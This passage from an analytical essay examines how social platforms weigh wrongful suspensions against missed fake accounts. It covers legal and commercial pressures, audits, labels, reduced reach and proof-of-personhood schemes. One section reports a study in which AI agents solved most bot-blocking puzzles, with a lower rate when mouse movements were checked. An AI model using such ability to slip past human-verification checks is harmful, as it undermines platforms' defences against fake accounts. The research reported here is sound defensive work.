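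A fairer test of neutrality than equal numbers of removals is whether the platform would have investigated the other side on the same evidence and removed its accounts at the same threshold. The numbers may differ under a neutral policy because one side cheats more. A government may also deserve closer scrutiny because it has public money and staff to spend on deception.

The definition of the forbidden behaviour can also favour one side. A rule against pasting identical messages mainly catches campaigns run by volunteers with little money, because a richer campaign can pay for software that gives every supporter a different text. The effect may therefore be political if one side has more money, even though neither the rule nor the classifier refers to any opinion.

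### How the law changes the threshold

The formula for weighing the two errors uses the harm each one does to everybody. A company has reason to use its own costs instead, and the law can change those. If the two errors cost a company the same, and a new law then makes a missed fake four times as costly to it as a wrongful removal, the probability that an account is fake that the company requires before removing it falls from 50% to 20%, although neither error has become more or less harmful to users.

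The European Union's Digital Services Act pushes in this direction. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, among other things. They must consider manipulation through "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

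The same articles treat harm to freedom of expression as a risk, so a company that suspended people carelessly would also break the law. In practice the two duties may not have equal force. A fake network that influences an election attracts press coverage, while thousands of separate wrongful suspensions are hard for a regulator to see. In December 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough about election risks after the first round of Romania's presidential vote. Such cases give companies a clear reason to remove more accounts. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other failings: its misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers data.

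Brazil's Supreme Court changed platforms' incentives more directly in June 2025. Under its ruling, courts presume that a platform is liable for illegal content spread by an artificial distribution network, such as a group of bots, even if nobody has reported it. The platform escapes liability if it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. The presumption applies only to illegal content, so it doesn't make every bot illegal. But a platform that is unsure whether bots are spreading a possibly defamatory post has good reason to remove both the post and the accounts.

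The ruling also exempts platforms from paying compensation when they remove a lawful post under a separate list of very serious content, such as incitement to terrorism. The author can still ask a court to restore the post. The exemption makes sense if hesitation could lead to deaths, but it also means that the platform loses little by guessing wrong about the author.

In the United States the law mostly leaves the threshold to the company. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing certain users or opinions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection of posts for its feed according to its own standards, because that selection is expression. A state can't interfere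 with it just to create what the state considers a better balance of opinions.

The decision is less clear about automated suspensions. The majority discussed feeds governed by rules about content, and a company may not be expressing an opinion when its classifier suspends accounts for posting too regularly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the constitutional protection might be weaker if a company left the decisions to an AI system. Until courts settle this, a suspended user in the United States usually has no legal way to make a platform apply a higher threshold.

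### American pressure in both directions

Constitutional protection has not stopped the US government from pressuring companies. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, began an inquiry into "tech censorship" and invited people whom platforms had banned to describe their experiences. That August its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned large technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans to comply with foreign rules such as the Digital Services Act. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act.

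The government has also sought removals. In October 2025 Facebook removed a group in which people shared sightings of immigration officers in Chicago, after the Justice Department contacted the company. Meta said the group had broken its policies against "coordinated harm". Both explanations may be true, since officials can alert a company to a real violation. But a broad rule about coordination makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company would have acted without the request.

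A company that operates in both Europe and the United States may face penalties for removing too little and political retaliation for removing too much. It could use different thresholds in different places, but these would be difficult to apply to an account with followers on both continents, because a suspension removes the account everywhere.

### Commercial reasons to remove more or less

Companies also have financial reasons both to remove fewer accounts and to remove more. Investors may sell a platform's shares if it removes the fake accounts that inflate its user figures. Twitter's shares fell by about 20% in one day in July 2018, after it reported a small drop in monthly users that it attributed partly to its efforts against spam and abuse. But advertisers don't want to pay to reach bots, and users may leave a site full of them. Suspending an account automatically is also cheaper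 than having an employee investigate it.

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents showing that Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. Meta charged suspects below that threshold higher prices instead. According to the formula, a 95% threshold implies that wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster active. That might be reasonable if a ban would ruin an honest business. But Meta earned money from every suspect it kept, while fraud victims bore much of the harm caused by its caution. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture of its work.

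Companies also have a commercial interest in keeping access to a market. Meta disclosed that Tanzania's regulator had asked it to remove content and that its platforms might be blocked there if it refused. Nairobi Leo, a Kenyan news site, reports that Meta removed two posts for breaking its own rules and made 15 other items unavailable in Tanzania. A company in this position may comply to protect its revenue, to keep the country's other users connected, or both.

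### Ways to check the power

Reformers have proposed several ways to make this power visible. Each would expose some abuses and miss others.

| Remedy | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | A company quietly requiring less evidence | Unequal choice of whom to investigate |
| Outside audit | Wrongful removals and uneven enforcement | Pressure that leaves no written record |
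| Researcher access | Fake networks the company has ignored | Private evidence behind a suspension |
| Disclosure of state requests | Orders and requests from governments | False reports by private people |

A published threshold would let people see whether a company lowers its standard before an election or after a threat from a minister. But a threshold of 0.95 means little unless the company also shows that its scores are calibrated. Publishing the threshold would not have helped the Tanzanian activists, because Twitter suspended them through its copyright process.

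An outside audit could reveal much more. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but an auditor may check that a company has procedures without re-examining any suspended accounts. To check for political bias, auditors would need to see the investigations a platform dropped as well as those that ended in removal, and know who requested each one. Dropped cases matter because nobody can appeal a decision to leave a ruling party's network alone. The auditors should be independent of governments as well as of platforms, or a ministry could use the audit to demand removals.

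A platform should not be able to replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. To prevent this, platforms could pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to appoint auditors for a fixed term. Companies are unlikely to adopt this voluntarily because they would lose control over their audits, which is a bigger loss to them than the money.

Researchers can find what a platform has missed or prefers to ignore, as DFRLab did in Uganda, but they can be as uneven as the platform in what they choose to investigate. Giving many research groups in different countries access to the platform's data would reduce that problem, provided the platform did not choose the groups.

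Disclosure of government requests is the easiest of these measures to adopt, and it can show whether a state or a company decided to act against an account. In December 2025 Meta acted against two prominent critics of Tanzania's government. allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2025) quotes Meta as saying that it restricted Maria Sarungi-Tsehai's Instagram account inside the country because of a legal order. Meta gave a different reason for removing the accounts of Mange Kimambi, an activist based in the United States. According to The Standard (Kenya)'s *US-based Tanzania activist protests after Meta deletes Instagram accounts*, Meta said that Kimambi had broken its rule against recreating accounts it had already removed.

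Access Now's *Tanzanian authorities and Meta must reverse course and respect human rights* attributes both actions to the regulator's request. The two versions of Kimambi's case could both be true if the regulator alerted Meta to a violation and Meta then punished it under its own rule. Disclosure would settle the question only if companies had to report every government request that preceded a removal, including requests they handled under their own rules.

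People can challenge a government's decision in court only if they know the government made it. Tanzania had blocked X since May 2025, which anyone there could discover by trying to open the site. The Rio Times' *Tanzania Court Orders X Ban Lifted* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, the country's High Court ruled the block unconstitutional and ordered the government to lift it immediately. A user whose account is removed under a platform's own rule may never learn that a government official was involved and could be sued.

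## Whether measures short of removal would be enough

A mistaken penalty does less damage if it is mild. Instead of removing a suspected account, a platform can ignore its likes, label it, show its posts to fewer people, ask its owner to prove they are human, or suspend it for a few days. If one of these measures stops most of the harm, the platform can use it on weaker evidence than removal requires.

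Suppose that removing a real person is ten times as bad as leaving a fake account up, so removal is better than doing nothing only if the probability that the account is fake exceeds about 91%. Suppose also that a milder measure prevents half the harm a fake account does, and does a real person 1% of the harm that removal would. That measure is better than doing nothing once the probability exceeds about 17% (0.1 divided by 0.6). It also raises the threshold for removal to about 95%, because removal now has to be better than the milder measure.

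### Ignoring suspect likes and shares

Ranking software shows popular posts to more people, so buying likes for a post also brings it more readers. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts the price of a Reddit upvote at 2 cents. About 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share out advertising revenue, which would make such purchases nearly worthless.

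In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, the loose threshold flags 180,000 of the 200,000 fakes and 98,000 of the 9.8 million people. If every account votes once and the platform ignores votes from flagged accounts, the fakes' share of the vote falls from 2% to 0.2%. The 98,000 people can still post, read and write to their friends, and most lose little, since one vote rarely changes what others see. The loss is greater if most of them belong to the same community, because posts that community supports will then spread less.

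Fake likes may matter mainly because of ranking. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports an experiment in which visible counts of likes, shares and comments had no significant effect on how accurate people thought a headline was or how willing they were to share it. Discounting fake likes would therefore remove much of what their buyers pay for, but it would not stop a fake account from sending abuse or asking for money.

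### Labels

In November 2025, X began to show on each profile the country or region from which it believes the account operates. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X showed half of them as operating elsewhere. Over the next 14 weeks, that half posted 13.1% less than it would have if its activity had followed the same trend as the other half's.

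The fall was 29.2% among accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% among those it placed in Asia. It was too small to detect among accounts placed in Europe, which are more likely to belong to Americans who have moved. The fall was also larger among accounts that had often promoted cryptocurrencies. Toxic replies to people in the United States fell by 16.9%.

Readers responded to each post much as before, probably because the label is on the profile page, which many of them never open. The label seems to have worked by making the accounts' operators more cautious. Even so, the accounts kept up about 87% of their expected activity, and the operators may have moved some of the rest to other accounts. X introduced the labels for everyone at once, so Chuai and colleagues can't rule out that something else at the time affected the two groups differently.

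A label on the post itself may influence readers more. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which warning labels reduced belief in the implied claims of AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. Labels can also make readers trust honest writers less. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the label made people more sceptical of a headline even when it was true or a person had written it.

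### When a label accuses the wrong person

Unlike a suspension notice, which goes to the user, a label can make other people think the user is a fraud. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) reports that the Israeli government condemned "fake 'Gazan' accounts" after X's labels appeared. One of the accounts appears to belong to a man who really is in Gaza. X labelled him as having connected through the British app store. He replied with a video filmed in front of tents, and said he had left Gaza only in 2012, to study in London. Three NBC journalists found that X had placed them in countries or regions they had recently visited.

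Location labels can also put people in danger. Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that X's labels could expose journalists and activists who have fled their countries. Users can show a region instead of a country, but there appeared to be no way to hide their location completely.

If a platform put the words "probably fake" on the 153,100 accounts that score between the loose and strict thresholds, the label would be wrong about 93,100 of them. The platform could answer the charge of defamation by using a label that only states a fact and lets readers draw their own conclusions. X's label did not say that an account was probably fake, but the man in Gaza still had to defend himself because others treated the label as proof.

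Chuai and colleagues recommend that platforms explain how uncertain the locations are, let users contest them, and never take enforcement action over a mismatch alone. These precautions are sensible, but a correction may come after the accusation has spread. A public label that implies deception therefore needs evidence nearly as strong as that needed for a suspension.

Some labels carry less risk. Reddit introduced an "App" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Such a label would suit the prayer app, which has no reason to hide its automation. The optional warnings that Schroeder and colleagues propose would be visible only to users who turned them on, so fewer people would see a mistaken one. But the researchers warn that swarms could file false reports to get their opponents labelled.

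### Reduced reach

A platform can leave an account up but stop recommending it to strangers. This prevents much of the harm from propaganda that needs a large audience. A real person who is wrongly suspected keeps their contacts and photographs, though a shopkeeper may lose customers.

Instagram announced a limit of this kind in September 2026. It will restrict recommendations of influencer profiles that do not disclose that they are AI-generated (Clarke, 2026, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*). The people who run these profiles know the rule and can comply with it.

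However, platforms often reduce an account's reach without telling its owner, which is known as shadow banning. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) explains that this is hard to observe from outside because platforms keep their ranking systems secret. It cites a survey in which users most often diagnosed a shadow ban from a drop in engagement (44%) or by checking from a second account (42%). A drop in engagement is weak evidence, since readers may have lost interest.

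Critics object that a hidden limit on an account is harder to contest than a ban. In 2023 X's software flagged a post by Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, as a possible breach of the company's policy against child abuse, and X restricted the account. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X did not tell Mekić, who learned of the restriction only when other users could not find the account.

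Mekić sued, and in July 2024 a Dutch court awarded damages. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on shadow banning and the duty to give reasons under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court also found that X's help centre did not let users communicate effectively with the company. Few people would go to court over a restriction that might end within days.

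The objection is to the secrecy. A platform can reduce an account's reach openly, with the same notice and appeal it offers for a suspension. Companies may fear that a notice would prompt the operator of a fake account to open another, but someone with many accounts can easily use one to check whether another is visible.

A notice may even make the measure more effective. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes a study of Facebook comments that broke the rules. When Facebook removed a comment and notified its author, the author became less likely to post similar ones. When Facebook only hid the comment, there was no significant effect. In the paper's own randomised trials, with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, filtering also changed what people saw but not how they behaved. Most of these users were presumably real people,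 and someone operating fake accounts might respond differently.

### Adding a challenge to the loose threshold

According to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), X says it may require a challenge after "unusual or automated-looking activity". Besides the selfie video and the phone's face or fingerprint recognition, X plans a challenge in which users wave a hand at the camera. Hutchinson thinks this could be less intrusive.

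Suppose the platform with 10 million accounts challenges everyone above the loose threshold and removes only those who fail. If 90% of the flagged fakes and 5% of the flagged people fail, it removes 162,000 fakes and 4,900 people. The strict threshold without a challenge removes the same number of people but only 120,000 fakes, which is 42,000 fewer.

The drawback is that 93,100 people who would have faced no action under the strict threshold must prove that their accounts are genuine. If removing a person is ten times as bad as leaving a fake up, the checks are worthwhile as long as the average check does less than about 4.5% of the harm of a removal (42,000 divided by 931,000). A quick fingerprint scan probably does much less harm than that, but requiring a dissident to send a company a video of their face could do far more.

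The advantage disappears if AI agents learn to pass. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of them. When versions of eight of the puzzles also checked whether the agent's clicks and movements fitted the solution, the same agent's success rate fell from 88% to 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on these versions, 45%. The table applies the two best scores to the example.

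| Share of flagged fakes that fail | Fakes removed | People removed | Share of removals that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the original assumption) | 162,000 | 4,900 | 97% |
| 67% (equal to the strict threshold) | 120,000 | 4,900 | 96% |
| 55% (best agent, movements checked) | 99,000 | 4,900 | 95% |
| 10% (best agent, answers only) | 18,000 | 4,900 | 79% |

Once more than a third of the fakes can pass the puzzle, the strict threshold alone removes more of them. The best agents in the test could already pass, and developers have since released stronger models. Many operators may still use cheaper programs that fail, so a puzzle could remain useful for a while as one test among several.

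The assumption about people may also be too optimistic. Human participants solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). At that rate about 6,600 of the flagged people would fail, not 4,900. The platform could give everyone three attempts, but an agent that passes 45% of single attempts would then get through about 83% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

### Proving that one is a distinct person

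Even a perfect test of humanity would not catch a person who runs 50 false identities by hand, because that person can pass it 50 times. To stop this, a platform needs to know that each account, or each small set of accounts, belongs to a different person. Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe how someone could show this without giving their name:

1. The person enrols with an issuer, which checks that they are real and gives them a digital credential.
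2. When they join a platform, they prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing the credential itself. This uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else.
3. They also prove that they have not exceeded the platform's limit on how often one credential can be used.

If each person's credential allowed at most three accounts, an operator who wanted 1,000 would need credentials from 334 people. An honest user could still keep a public account and a private one without the platform learning who they were. Such credentials are a technical form of Lamo and Calo's suggestion that a trusted third party certify people as human. A dissident would still need an issuer that their government could not pressure, because the issuer may see their documents or face when they enrol.

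The checks that platforms had adopted by late 2026 mostly do less than this. In March, Reddit said it would ask accounts to "verify humanness" in rare cases where they seemed automated, and might restrict those that failed. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit began with Face ID and passkeys (logins stored on a user's device) and was considering World ID, which scans people's faces with an orb-shaped device. One person could pass a Face ID check for many accounts. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying that Face ID "actually just proves there's a person there".

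Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that the company may ask for a video selfie or identity document and compare the face in it with the user's profile photographs. The comparison can show that the account's owner has returned, but it is little use to someone who never posted a picture of themselves. Meta also offers a free "Facebook Verified" badge. Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, argue that the badge falls short of what users deserve and that Britain's regulator should set standards for such schemes.

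Proof of personhood also has limits that better cryptography can't remove. People can sell or lend their credentials, and thieves can take over verified accounts. The gaming platform FACEIT makes some players repeat a face scan because people buy profiles that someone else has verified, according to its *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ*. A credential doesn't show that someone's opinions are their own, so paid campaigners could pass verification.

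### Who is shut out

Schroeder and colleagues call proof of humanity "no panacea", partly because millions of people online have no identity documents and biometric checks threaten privacy. Others lack a suitable device. According to Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*, its selfie check needs a mobile device with a camera app, and people whose device has been "used too many times for verification" should try or borrow another. A family that shares a phone could have trouble with that limit, and a classifier might already have flagged their accounts because they share it.

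The people who fail a challenge are therefore unlikely to be a random 5%. If 4,900 of the 98,000 flagged people have no working camera, a selfie check could remove all of them and nobody else. The total number of wrongful removals would be no higher than under the strict threshold, but they would fall on the poorest users. A platform could reduce this unfairness by offering several kinds of check and a human reviewer for anyone who can't complete them. Each alternative also gives operators of fake accounts another way to pass, so the platform would have to measure how many fakes used it.

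### Temporary suspension

A temporary suspension stops nearly all of an account's activity while it lasts. A real person loses access to their audience and messages during that time but does not have to rebuild the account afterwards. Suspension makes most sense when investigators or an appeal can establish whether the account is authentic before the suspension ends. Otherwise the platform has to restore fake accounts along with real ones.

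A failed challenge can lead to a similar delay. Google makes people who fail its selfie check twice wait 30 days to try again. That check controls access to only certain features, but a social media company with the same rule could silence someone for a month because they have a poor camera. A platform could limit the harm by blocking only public posts and messages to strangers, so that a suspended user could still reach friends and download photographs.

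### When removal is still needed

If a platform has strong evidence that an account is fake and deceptive, milder measures spare almost no real users from wrongful removal and leave some of the harm in place. Removal is also better when an account can seriously harm one person at a time. A romance scammer doesn't need the platform to recommend the account and can win a victim's trust in private messages, where the victim may never see a label. A harasser can likewise harm a critic with a message that only the critic reads.

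Networks that people run by hand can also survive most of these measures, because their operators can pass the checks. The platform has to investigate these networks and remove the false accounts it finds.

The number of bots can also make removal necessary. Digg, a rival of Reddit, shut down in March 2026 after it failed to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. Reddit kept removing spam accounts when it introduced labels and human checks.

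### Trials that could settle the question

A platform could test the milder measures by randomly assigning accounts that score between its loose and strict thresholds to receive no action, discounted votes, reduced reach with a notice, a challenge or a suspension. It could then compare how many people each group reached, how many complaints of fraud and abuse it caused, and how many genuine users gave up. If the accounts under a milder measure did little more harm than the suspended ones, suspension would be unnecessary for accounts with those scores.

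The platform should assign all accounts in a suspected network to the same group. Otherwise an operator whose accounts lost reach could shift work to its accounts in the untreated group, and the measure would look more effective than it was. The trial should also last several months, because the effect of X's location labels grew for about four weeks before levelling off, and operators may need longer to find a way around a new measure.

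A challenge needs two further tests. The platform could try it on users it knows to be genuine, including some with old phones or disabilities, to learn how many people fail. About 1,800 people from each group would be enough to measure a failure rate of around 5% to within one percentage point. The platform could also attack the challenge with its own AI agents to learn how many fakes pass, and repeat the attack whenever a stronger model came out.
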